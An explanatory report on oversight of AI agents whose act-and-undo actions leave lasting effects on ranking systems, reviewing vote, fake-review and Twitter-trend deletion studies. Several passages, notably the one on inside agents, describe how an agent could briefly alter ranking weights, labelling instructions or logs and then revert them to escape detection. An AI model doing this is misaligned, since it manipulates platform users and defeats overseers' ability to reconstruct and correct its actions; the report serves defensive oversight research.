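# Overseeing AI agents whose harmful effects outlast the evidence of their actions

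## How can an action be undone while its effect remains?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools or accounts, with little step-by-step direction. Many of the platforms where agents act, such as shops, social networks and music services, depend on a *ranking system*, which is software that orders items for display using signals such as clicks, likes, sales and recency. A *recommender system* does this separately for each user. An agent that adds a like, edits an entry or changes a setting changes the ranking's inputs, and it can undo the change a few minutes later.

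An *undone action* is an action whose direct entry someone has withdrawn, such as a removed like, a deleted post, a reverted edit or a setting switched back. Withdrawing the entry does not reverse its consequences. For example, a like may move an item up the page before someone removes it, and people may click on the item because it moved up. Those clicks remain after the like is removed. A *persistent effect* is a difference in rankings, model parameters or human behaviour that remains after the action is undone.

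### From signals to positions

Most ranking systems score each item and sort by score. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) writes the score as $s(u,i,c)$, the predicted value of showing item $i$ to user $u$ in context $c$, such as the time of day or the device. The system learns from logged behaviour to predict this value, computes it for a large set of candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order.

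The social network X has published much of its code, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers some 1,700 posts, drops any older than 48 hours, and uses a model to predict the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each remaining post. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the weights from X's 2023 release, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply would get 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 from these three. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights are kept at their old values, the same post would get 0.12.

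*How the Lobsters front page works* (Raykar, 2026) explains that Lobsters, a discussion site about computing, ranks stories by adding the base-10 logarithm of each story's votes to its submission time, measured in units of 22 hours. A story therefore needs roughly ten times the votes to stay level with one submitted 22 hours later, and its early votes raise its score more than later ones do.

### The feedback loop

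People look at the top of a list more than at the rest of it. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines this position bias as the probability that a user notices an item at position $k$. Researchers commonly model that probability as proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a steeper drop. A click is therefore evidence both that the item appealed to someone and that it was placed where someone would see it, so software that treats every click as a sign of appeal alone confuses appeal with placement.

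The result is a *feedback loop*, in which a high position brings attention that the system then counts as a reason for a high position. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) describe how exposure changes what people do, their behaviour changes the data, and the new data change later exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even small distortions compound in such a loop.

### Ten likes for one hour

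Suppose a page has two slots. The top slot gets 60 clicks an hour and the second gets 40, regardless of which item is in each. Every click or like adds one point to an item's score. Item A starts with 100 points and item B with 105, so B is on top. An agent adds 10 likes to A, which raises it to 110 points and moves it into the top slot. After one hour, the agent removes those likes.

| | A, with the brief likes | B, with the brief likes | A, without them | B, without them |
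|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 (110 while the likes stand) | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| After 1 hour, likes removed | 160 | 145 | 140 | 165 |
| After 10 hours | 700 | 505 | 500 | 705 |

Removing the added likes takes 10 points from A, but by then A has collected 60 clicks to B's 40 and keeps the top slot. After ten hours A has 700 points instead of 500. The extra 200 points are clicks by ordinary visitors, and none of the added likes remain, so someone who checked A's likes then would find nothing wrong.

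The number of likes hardly matters once it is enough to put A above B. Four likes would have left A at 104, still below B, and changed nothing, while a hundred would have had the same effect as ten. How long the likes stay in place matters more. A gains 20 clicks an hour on B while it is on top, so it makes up the original 5-point gap in 15 minutes. If the agent removes the likes before then, B returns to the top and A keeps only a few extra clicks. After 15 minutes, removing them no longer restores the original order.

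The arithmetic assumes that clicks count forever and that position alone drives them. If clicks lose value over time instead, A's advantage stops growing but remains. Suppose every point loses a tenth of its value each hour. A's score then levels off near 600 and B's near 400. Without the likes, those scores would have been reversed. Even if the system counted only the last hour's clicks, A would stay on top, 60 to 40, because the loop replaces old clicks as fast as they expire.

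Decay does give chance a role, because real clicks vary around the 60/40 split. The shorter the system's memory, the sooner a lucky run of clicks for B reverses the order. Decay by the age of the item is a more reliable remedy. On Lobsters, or under X's 48-hour limit, A and B both drop out of contention, and the swap then matters only through any lasting effects it had elsewhere.

The weaker assumption is that position alone drives clicks. If B is the better item, some people will pick it from the lower slot. But B must draw more than 60 clicks there to regain the higher slot, so it has to be more than one and a half times as attractive as A.

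*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked nearly 1,200 paid online workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The workers picked the upper answer 52% of the time when the page did not explain the order, and 59% when a label called it the most popular, which is close to the 60:40 split in the example. The researchers then simulated a crowd that behaved this way. When the two answers were close in quality, a head start of 10 votes usually kept the worse one on top even after 20,000 votes. When one answer was much better, it won regardless of the head start. Unlike the agent's likes, the simulated head start was never removed, but 10 votes in 20,000 make no difference by themselves.

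Burghardt and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, a ranking that puts the most recently picked answer on top. In their model, the upper position adds about 18 percentage points to an answer's chance of being picked, so manipulating the order once leaves an 18-point difference after one pick, about 3 points after two and less than 1 after three. The effect of manipulation fades almost at once, but so does the effect of honest votes, and this ranking did worst of the methods they compared when one answer was clearly better.

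Most deployed systems fall between these extremes, with scores that combine popularity and many other features. The example is still relevant to them because the theory in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) applies as long as popularity is part of the score.

### Where the effect is stored

A counter is easy to reverse. Removing a like subtracts exactly the amount that adding it contributed, and only the clicks that followed remain. Other data stores are harder to reverse.

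**Cached lists.** Sorting everything again for each visitor takes a lot of computation, so platforms store results and reuse them. Hacker News, another discussion site, re-ranked its stories individually to save work, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013). *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026) reports that the marketplace Allegro refreshes the index behind one of its recommenders once a day. An edit in place during the refresh could therefore affect suggestions until the next day, even if it is undone sooner. Twitter refreshed its list of trending topics every five minutes, but *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) found that it did not check whether the tweets it counted still existed, which people exploited on a large scale.

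Model parameters are the numbers that a model learns from logged behaviour. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) says that a listening event at Yandex Music reaches the model in service after a median of 45 minutes, and after 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. An action that stands for an hour can therefore affect the parameters before anyone undoes it. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a ranker that the streaming service Tubi retrains daily. There, the same action might miss the training run, or it might be included and affect the ranker for a day or more.

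Deleting a log entry does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. Research on machine unlearning tries to remove that influence without full retraining, and *ERASE* (2026) benchmarks such methods for recommenders. Even full retraining does not remove it completely. In *TRU* (2026), Zhou, Tam and colleagues retrained two recommenders from scratch on clothing purchases, leaving out the data of certain deleted users, and counted how often those users' items still appeared in top-20 lists. Appearances fell by only 12.4% in one system (from 6,604 to 5,784) and 18.3% in the other (from 7,404 to 6,048), because other customers' purchases kept the items visible.

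This dataset was fixed, and nothing suggests that the deleted users had caused the other purchases. In a live system, some of the remaining data would result from the deleted action, and retraining would treat that data as valid and keep it.

Wikipedia releases periodic snapshots of its text, and AI developers train on them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the snapshot, and that about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. An edit captured in the snapshot stays in every copy of it, even if editors later revert the live page.

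Visitors who found A in the top slot may bookmark it, come back, or believe what it told them. Psychologists call part of this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read about a warehouse fire, learn a cause, and then learn that the cause was wrong. The correction lowers their reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of people who never read it, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence from 435 participants for one explanation, that people only partly update their mental picture of the event. The effect is not universal. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed results on whether retracted claims keep affecting impressions of a person. A deleted post usually comes with no correction,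 so its readers have even less reason to revise what they think.

### Three durations

Three lengths of time are easy to run together here:

- the action's duration, meaning how long the like, edit or setting stands;
- the evidence's duration, meaning how long anyone keeps a record from which an investigator could reconstruct the action;
- the effect's duration, meaning how long rankings, models or people differ from what they would otherwise have been.

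The oversight problem arises when the effect outlasts both the action and the evidence. In the two-item example, the action lasts one hour. If the platform keeps a record of removed likes for a week and A holds the top slot for a month, then for the last three weeks the ranking is still wrong and nobody can show why. If A lost the slot after a day instead, investigators could still use the record for another six days.

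How long the evidence lasts also depends on which copy one checks. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the full revision history of French Wikipedia, omits reverted edits from its tables of text additions and deletions. A researcher who checked only those tables would find no trace of vandalism that had been reverted, but the dataset's table of revisions still lists both the vandalism and its reversal.

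Undoing an action is not suspicious in itself. *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020) reports a survey in which over 80% of participants had deleted at least one of their social media posts. The most common reason, given by 64% of those people, was that the post had become irrelevant. Quick reversals are ordinary too. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counts 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers themselves reverted 1,375 of these, about 11%. Typically, a person breaks the formatting, notices a minute later and restores the page. An overseer who treated every act-and-undo pair as an attack would mostly flag harmless cleanup.

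### Agents outside and inside the platform

An outside agent acts through a user account and can do what a user can, such as like, post, buy, review or delete. The evidence about it is split between the platform, which has the account's activity and the changes in the ranking, and the agent's developer or the user who runs it, who has the instructions and the agent's record of its steps. The platform can see that a like was added and then removed, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

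An argument over what an outside agent did can depend on records on the developer's machines, as in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops for users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that a US federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent. Amazon has since accused Perplexity of telling that court something inconsistent with its own servers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

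An inside agent works for the platform and has permission to change its settings, data or code. Instead of adding likes to one item, it can change how much a like counts for every item. The operator holds practically all the evidence of such a change. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, and X sets the live values elsewhere at runtime, sometimes differently for different experimental groups. If an agent raised a weight for an hour and then restored it, an outsider who compared the public code before and after would see no difference. Publishing the weights from time to time, as X did in August 2026, would not reveal a change made and reversed between two publications.

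The same code shows where the effect of such a change could persist. When X switches the feature on, its language model Grok attaches labels such as "spam" to posts, and the ranking software reads the labels from a cache. An agent could alter the labelling instructions, let the system label posts for an hour and then restore the old instructions. Posts could still be filtered using that hour's labels until something overwrote them, even though the instructions were correct again. An inside agent may also be able to edit the logs, in which case the operator's evidence is only as reliable as the controls that keep the agent from changing them.

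## How long can a brief action change a ranking?

The two-item example showed by arithmetic how the effect of a brief boost can last after the boost is removed. Researchers have tested for such effects on real platforms, usually by adding one vote or a false count to randomly chosen items and later comparing them with items left alone. Some effects lasted at least four days, others at least two months. But in nearly all of these experiments the added vote or count stayed in place, so they provide only indirect evidence about actions that are undone. Several also tested platforms as they worked ten or twenty years ago.

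### A single random vote

In the best-known experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) gave a single random vote to some comments on an unnamed news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. One up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Aral later wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review (2014) that the bias persisted over five months.

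This site sorted comments by recency, so the extra vote could not move a comment up the page. It changed only the score that readers saw. A higher score led more readers to vote and improved some of their opinions of the comment. A displayed count can therefore have a lasting effect even when it doesn't affect the ranking.

On average, down-votes did not change comments' final scores. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers who saw a down-vote added another while others voted the comment back up, and that the two reactions cancelled out.

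Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program randomly gave the newest post an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote every two minutes, then recorded each post's score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5.15%. The researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups, so these differences come from other people's votes.

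The effect was uneven, so an agent that adds one vote will usually change nothing but occasionally change a great deal. Half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. The up-voted posts averaged a little over 32 points, according to Collins in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so the average gain was about three points. Most of that gain came from the few posts that reached high scores. An up-voted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach 2,000 points. The effect also varied by community, and was significant in only 22% of the top 500 subreddits (Reddit's topic sections).

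A separate program repeated the test on 96,486 comments, leaving 28,952 of them untouched, and the result was nearly the opposite. Up-votes did not significantly raise the average score, while down-votes, which readers of the other site had offset, lowered it by 37.4%. The likely explanation, according to Glenski and Weninger, is that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote could hide a comment from readers who might have voted it back up.

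### What if someone had withdrawn the vote?

The votes in the Reddit experiment were subtracted in the analysis but stayed on the site for the full four days, so the experiment did not directly test withdrawing a vote. It does provide indirect evidence, because the programs waited between zero and 60 minutes before voting. A vote cast immediately differs from one cast an hour later only because it is also present during the post's first hour. If both lead to the same final score, the vote's presence during that hour had little effect, and a vote withdrawn at the end of the hour would probably have had little lasting effect.

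Glenski and Weninger compared the cumulative score distributions of up-voted and untouched posts. The largest gap between the distributions, where 0 means no difference, was similar for immediate votes (0.087) and votes cast after an hour (0.078). Average scores did not differ significantly by delay either, which surprised the researchers.

For comments, by contrast, the gap was between 0.043 and 0.063 when the up-vote came within ten minutes, but only 0.021 when it came after an hour, which is too small to distinguish clearly from chance. An up-vote on a comment had most of its effect early, so withdrawing it after an hour would probably have been too late.

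This reasoning assumes that the effects of separate hours add up, which may not be true in a feedback loop. It is a rough guide to what a withdrawal experiment might find, and it suggests that the result would depend on how quickly people stop looking at an item.

### The same market, run eight times

A song normally has only one history, so nobody can see how it would have done without early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants in two experiments. In each experiment, about 1,400 people chose songs without seeing what others had done. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world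 had downloaded each song.

Every world began with the same songs, the same mix of people, and all counts at zero. Since a song's quality was the same in every world, any difference in how well it did had to come from who happened to arrive early, what they chose, and how later arrivals reacted.

The worlds diverged considerably. The best songs, judged by the choices of the group that saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In the first experiment the site placed songs at random on a grid. In the second it listed them by number of downloads, which made success both more unequal and harder to predict, so a few early downloads from an agent would probably have mattered more in that layout.

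Salganik and Watts tested deliberate interference in 2008, with 12,207 participants. They inverted the popularity shown to listeners, so unpopular songs appeared popular and popular ones unpopular. According to Glenski and Weninger, the false popularity became real over time. This happened to most songs, but the very best ones recovered.

The false counts stayed in the totals, so the experiment probably overstates how long a false count would affect a ranking if it were later removed. The recovery of the best songs is stronger evidence, because it happened while the false counts still put them at a disadvantage.

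### Fake reviews that Amazon deleted

Fake reviews on Amazon are closer to actions that are later undone, because many of them disappear. Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund the price of the product once the reviewer posts a five-star review. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers did this between October 2019 and June 2020. The median recruitment campaign lasted six days.

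| | After recruitment began | After recruitment stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars at its peak | began to fall after one to two weeks, and ended below where it started |
| New reviews per week | nearly doubled | began to fall after one to two weeks |
| Units sold per week | rose from about 16 to about 20 | fell after the last week of recruitment |
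| Position in search results | improved substantially | stayed close to its improved level for two months |

The products' sales and ratings soon fell, but their better search position remained, which He and colleagues attribute to inertia in how Amazon ranks results. An investigator who checked only sales after two months might conclude that the campaign's effects had ended, even though its products still appeared higher in searches. But the fake reviews may not explain the whole improvement, since sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising when they began recruiting reviewers.

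Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but the median time from posting to deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100. Many deletions therefore came near the end of the two months or later. The figures show that a better position can outlast a campaign, but they do not separate the weeks before a product lost its reviews from the weeks after.

In mid-March 2020 Amazon removed far more reviews than usual, and without the usual delay, which gives some idea of what faster deletion can do. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) compares 78 products whose sellers began recruiting around that time with 1,412 whose sellers began at other times. Matching the products on age, ratings and number of reviews left 48 of the first group and 987 of the second.

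The products caught in the purge had no significant increase in reviews, and their sales kept falling. Their sales rank rose by about 22% (a higher number means fewer sales), while the other products' rank fell by 31% relative to theirs. Deleting the reviews quickly seems to have prevented the extra sales, whereas reviews were usually deleted after sellers had already made those sales.

The group contained only 48 products, and the purge coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic, when demand for some kinds of goods changed abruptly. The comparison removes only shocks that affected all products alike, so these changes in demand could still distort the result. Still, this is the most direct evidence among these studies that a short-lived false signal has a smaller effect.

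### Switching a feed on and off

An agent inside a platform can change what people see without adding any votes or reviews. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change on X in 2023. They randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative, but the opposite switch had almost no effect. Part of the reason is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following them after switching it off. These follows resemble the ordinary clicks in the two-item example because users made them freely and restoring the old setting did not remove them.

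In earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, researchers switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. Widmer, one of the researchers on the X study, told PsyPost (2026) that nobody had documented this asymmetry before. If an investigator turns a setting off and nothing changes, the setting may have had no effect, or it may have had one that turning it off does not reverse.

However, no participant in the experiment switched feeds in both directions. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed stayed on it for the seven weeks, and those who left it had been using it before the study began. An hour on a changed setting might lead to few new follows or none. The University of St.Gallen reports strong effects on views about current policy issues but none on which party people said they identified with.

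### What makes an effect last or fade

The quality of the competing items matters, as the recovery of the best songs suggests. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose the better option anyway. Their choices raise its share, which gives others a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. This requires enough people who choose independently and can find the better option. The difference in quality must also be large enough. In the simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, a much better answer overcame any head start, but a slightly better one usually did not.

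Poor quality can also lower a boosted item's rating later. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews on their products rose by roughly 70%. Buyers were in effect correcting the rating, though the products' search position hardly changed.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offers a similar case. Its users can star a project to show interest, and some project owners buy fake stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) compares the stars that projects gained from month to month:

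| A 1% increase in | Next month's real stars | The month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Real stars were followed by more real stars throughout the study period, while fake stars were followed by a small gain that turned into a loss after two months. These are correlations, and the study notes that an inexperienced, short-sighted owner might both buy stars and run a project that few people want. But the pattern makes sense if visitors look past the star count and find little activity. The study does not estimate what happens after GitHub removes the fake stars.

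The effect also depends on the item's history. New Amazon products with few reviews gained more sales from fake reviews than established products did. A study by He found that they also kept more of the gain, even though their ratings fell further afterwards. A few reviews make up much more of the evidence about a new product than about one with thousands of reviews.

How long an effect lasts also depends on how quickly a platform discounts old signals and how often it retrains its models, but none of these experiments varied either, so they cannot show how much each matters. Users on X kept their follows after switching the algorithm off, which suggests that retraining would not remove every effect.

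## Has anyone removed the evidence and kept the effect?

Unlike most of the experiments above, two studies of Twitter (renamed X in 2023) examined cases where people withdrew their posts or likes soon after adding them. The first shows that the effect on the platform's ranking remained after the withdrawals. The second found suspicious withdrawals among more than a billion deletions, but could not check whether they had moved anything up a ranking. Both relied on *deletion notices*, which record that someone removed something and when, but don't necessarily include what was removed.

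### Trends that outlived their posts

Twitter's trends list showed words and hashtags that had suddenly become popular. Elmas and colleagues found that its five-minute updates also counted deleted posts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and relies on the result later, when it may no longer be true.

The effect persists here for a different reason than in the two-item example, where real clicks kept item A in place. Reddit ranks threads by the votes that remain when it computes the ranking, so Elmas and colleagues think it is probably safe from Twitter's flaw. Reddit would still be exposed to the feedback loop.

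A search for a keyword after it trends finds only the posts that haven't been deleted. Elmas and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Internet Archive's copy of a stream containing a random 1% of all tweets, along with deletion notices giving the exact time of each removal. The archive had stored the posts as they appeared, so the researchers could still read the deleted ones. Twitter confirmed that the notices recorded deletions by users, not by its moderators.

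The researchers began with one random trend per day, 2,010 in total, and read the first ten sampled posts for each. For 182 trends, the earliest from June 2015, these posts were meaningless strings of words that soon disappeared. After labelling another 4,255 trends, the researchers settled on a simple rule that flagged a trend if the sample contained at least four deleted posts of this kind and more than 45% of all such posts had been deleted. On trends set aside for testing, the rule caught 98.9% of the cases and wrongly flagged no trends.

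That accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who labelled the trends looked for much the same pattern. Better evidence comes from a test account that the researchers let the operators take over. In six months, it posted and deleted 563 such tweets, containing keywords that were about to trend.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule flagged 108,682 accounts and 32,895 trends, counting a keyword once for each day it trended. These are lower bounds. Four posts in a 1% sample correspond to about 400 on the whole site, so the method misses smaller campaigns. It would be nearly useless against a single account that posts once and deletes the post, since that post has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

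### Did the deleted posts cause the trends?

The historical list of trends gave only dates, so it could not show whether the deletions came before or after a keyword trended. To find out, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends in Turkey and worldwide every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. This gave them 1,650 manipulated trends with precise times. In 1,166 of these, or 70.6%, every sampled post containing the keyword was gone before the keyword started trending.

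Elmas and colleagues argue that the deleted posts created most of the trends and did not merely help along keywords that were already popular:

- In 90.6% of the cases, posts deleted on the same day made up at least half of everything the sample held about the keyword before it trended. Only 3.7% looked like existing trends that a campaign had pushed higher.
- The posts typically appeared about five minutes before the keyword trended, which matches the list's refresh time. For other trends the median was 63 minutes.
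- Almost all the manipulated keywords entered the list in the top ten, while other keywords entered at any rank from 1 to 50 about equally often.

"At least half" leaves room for genuine posts to have contributed. The 1,166 cases are stronger evidence, although a 1% sample can miss a small genuine discussion. If 100 other people had posted the keyword, the sample would have missed all of them about 37% of the time. With 400 other people, roughly the size of the smallest campaigns the rule could detect, that falls to about 2%, so the sample would rarely have missed a genuine discussion as large as the campaign itself.

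The manipulated trends stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top ten. The deleted posts may not explain all of that time. Other users, including the clients who had paid for a trend, often posted the keyword too and did not delete their posts, and some campaigns were repeated. The manipulated trends also tended to enter the list at night and the others in the morning, so weaker competition may have helped the manipulated ones last. The study therefore gives strong evidence that deleted posts put keywords on the list, but weaker evidence about how long those posts alone kept them there.

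In September 2018, one campaign put a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" on Twitter's trending list in Turkey. News outlets reported on it, and a large, mostly negative public reaction spread it further. By then the posts that had started it were gone, and academics who studied the hashtag attributed it to ordinary users. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, counts at least five studies that made this mistake.

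In the summer of 2019, manipulated keywords made up 47.5% of the top five trends in Turkey on an average day, and 19.7% of the top ten worldwide. The Turkish figure holds only for the top five, although *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), a statement from the researchers' Swiss university, EPFL, says that 47% of local trends in Turkey were fake. Across the top 50 since 2015, the share was 6.6%, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

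All of these campaigns were Turkish. The researchers looked for the same pattern in other languages but could not confirm any cases. By 2023 Elmas had seen such campaigns in Brazil and the United States, but had measured them only in Turkey.

### What Twitter did

Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019. Twitter acknowledged the attacks but, according to EPFL, declined to make any changes. When the researchers reported it again in June 2020, Twitter promised to forward the details to the relevant team but, according to EPFL, did not answer follow-up emails.

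By July 2020 Twitter had suspended 27,731 of the 108,682 accounts, and another 21,106 had disappeared for other reasons, but more than half were still on the site. In June 2020 Twitter also published data on 7,340 accounts that it had removed for running a centrally managed network. The researchers recognised 77 of them from the fake trends. They could identify 27 from Twitter's data, because the operators had failed to delete some posts. They needed the archive to identify the other 50, about two-thirds of the 77, because Twitter had left deleted tweets out of its release.

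Elmas's follow-up study extends the record to 2022 and identifies 212,000 accounts. Twitter had purged such accounts in bulk at least six times since June 2018, and the operators replaced them each time. In February 2023, about 200 accounts posted the same phrase within one minute and then deleted their posts. The phrase reached first place on Twitter's trending list in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

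The flaw therefore remained after two reports and at least six purges. Removing accounts did not help because X still counted deleted posts, and the obvious remedy was to stop counting them. There seems to be no later public test, so it is unclear whether X has fixed the flaw since 2023.

### Likes that came and went

Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, worked from a complete record instead of a sample. Twitter sold its business customers a stream called the Compliance Firehose that sent a notice whenever a user deleted a post or withdrew a like, so that customers could delete their own copies within 24 hours. Each notice included the action, account, item and time, but not the content.

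The researchers collected these notices for 30 days from 26 April 2021, keeping only accounts that deleted at least ten posts in a day. That left about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts. Much of this activity looks like routine cleanup. About 68% of the accounts deleted posts on only one day, and half of those mostly deleted posts more than a year old.

Withdrawing a like once may just correct a slip of the thumb. Torres-Lugo and colleagues looked for accounts that had liked and unliked the same post over and over before its author deleted it. They found groups of such accounts in four steps:

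1. They linked each liker to the post, and the post to the author who deleted it, noting how many times the liker had withdrawn a like.
2. They dropped likers with fewer than five withdrawals on the same post, which removed 93.5% of them.
3. They took the posts out of the network, so that likers connected directly to authors.
4. They kept only connected groups of ten or more accounts, which were 1.7% of the groups.

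This left 1,884 accounts. Most groups had one central author and several likers. The stream also sends a notice when a liked post is deleted, so one of the five withdrawals might have come from a deletion rather than from the liker. The other four would still require someone to like, unlike and re-like the post several times, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

The researchers suspect that the aim was to influence ranking, since Twitter gave priority to posts with many likes. They did not measure any effect on ranking, and could not have done so from the notices, which don't record where a post appeared or who saw it. Repeatedly adding and withdrawing likes could have pushed a post up if the ranking counted each new like as fresh activity, but ten rounds might have achieved little more than one if it counted only the likes in place at the time. The study is good evidence of coordination,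 but it does not show a persistent effect. It also covers only posts that were eventually deleted, and the researchers expect that a search of all withdrawn likes would find many more such accounts.

### What public counts miss

Researchers without access to the paid stream had estimated deletions from the number of posts shown on an account's profile. If that number falls from 500 to 400 overnight, the account must have deleted at least 100 posts, but it may have deleted 150 and written 50 new ones. Torres-Lugo and colleagues compared these estimates with the notices and found that the estimates averaged 94 deletions a day when the real average was 171, an undercount of 45%.

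The method is worse for quickly undone actions than that average suggests, because the comparison includes only cases in which the public count fell. If an account publishes a post and deletes it between two checks, the count does not change and the estimate detects nothing.

In September 2021, about three and a half months after the data collection ended, the researchers checked how many of the accounts Twitter had suspended:

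| Accounts | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| In the like-and-unlike groups | 1,884 | 20.1% |
| Deleted ten or more posts on one day only | 7,938,077 | 7.3% |
| Deleted ten or more posts on all 30 days | 27,065 | 6.4% |
| Exceeded Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day | 1,715 | 0.76% |

Twitter had suspended one in five accounts in the like-and-unlike groups, almost three times the rate for people who deleted on a single day. The data do not show why, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the likes.

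The most striking apparent failure of enforcement, the 13 suspensions among 1,715 accounts in the last row, is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of those accounts may have had permission to exceed the limit, as Amazon's customer service account apparently did. Delays in Twitter's data may also have made some accounts falsely appear to exceed it. Only 120 accounts went over the limit on more than one day.

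### Who can still obtain deletion notices?

An outside researcher would find it hard to repeat either study on X in 2026. X still provides the notices, but only to enterprise customers. A July 2026 version of its *Compliance Firehose API* lists deleted posts and deleted likes among the events reported. X's *About the Enterprise API* gives no price and refers buyers to the sales team. Two newer streams, also for enterprise customers, report deleted posts, but X does not list deleted likes among their events. Twitter had also restricted the 1% sample to enterprise customers by April 2024, according to its documentation.

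Other sources have closed as well. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In June 2024 X made likes private, according to *When “Likers” Go Private* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). Someone watching a post can no longer see which accounts liked it or which later removed their likes.

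European law may restore some of researchers' access to X's data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly for obstructing researchers. X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop contract terms that forbid them from collecting it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months from July 2026 to make these changes. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient.

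But a deleted post is no longer public, and X's announced commitments don't mention deletion notices. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out that X has promised only "appropriate volumes of data", without defining them. Their concern comes from experience with Meta and TikTok, which already run research services under the same law. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac (2026) used two test accounts to record everything that Instagram and TikTok showed them during two election periods, then requested the same posts through the official services.

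Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Some had already reached millions of views. The services also add new material up to four days late, so a post that its author deletes within minutes may never appear in them. Bekavac and Palmieri also found that the platforms remove labels showing that they had lowered a post's ranking. An investigator would then lack evidence of both the action and its effect.

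Bluesky, a smaller social network, is much more open. Anyone can read its live stream of public events, and Bluesky's *Jetstream SDK* shows how to pick out deletions. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a research project that recommends posts about academic papers, already tracks new posts, likes and deletions, and marks the deleted posts in its database. A study like the one on Twitter's trends would be feasible there if someone was recording before the deletions. Recreating the Internet Archive's public collection would be harder, because the documentation for the AT Protocol, which Bluesky runs on, discourages bulk archives out of respect for users' deletions.

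On the largest platforms, the remaining route is to request internal records. The European Commission (2025) has adopted rules that let approved researchers apply for such data to study systemic risks in the EU. The first requests were only starting in May 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A request for deletion records could succeed only if the platform had kept them.

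## What changes when the actor is an AI agent?

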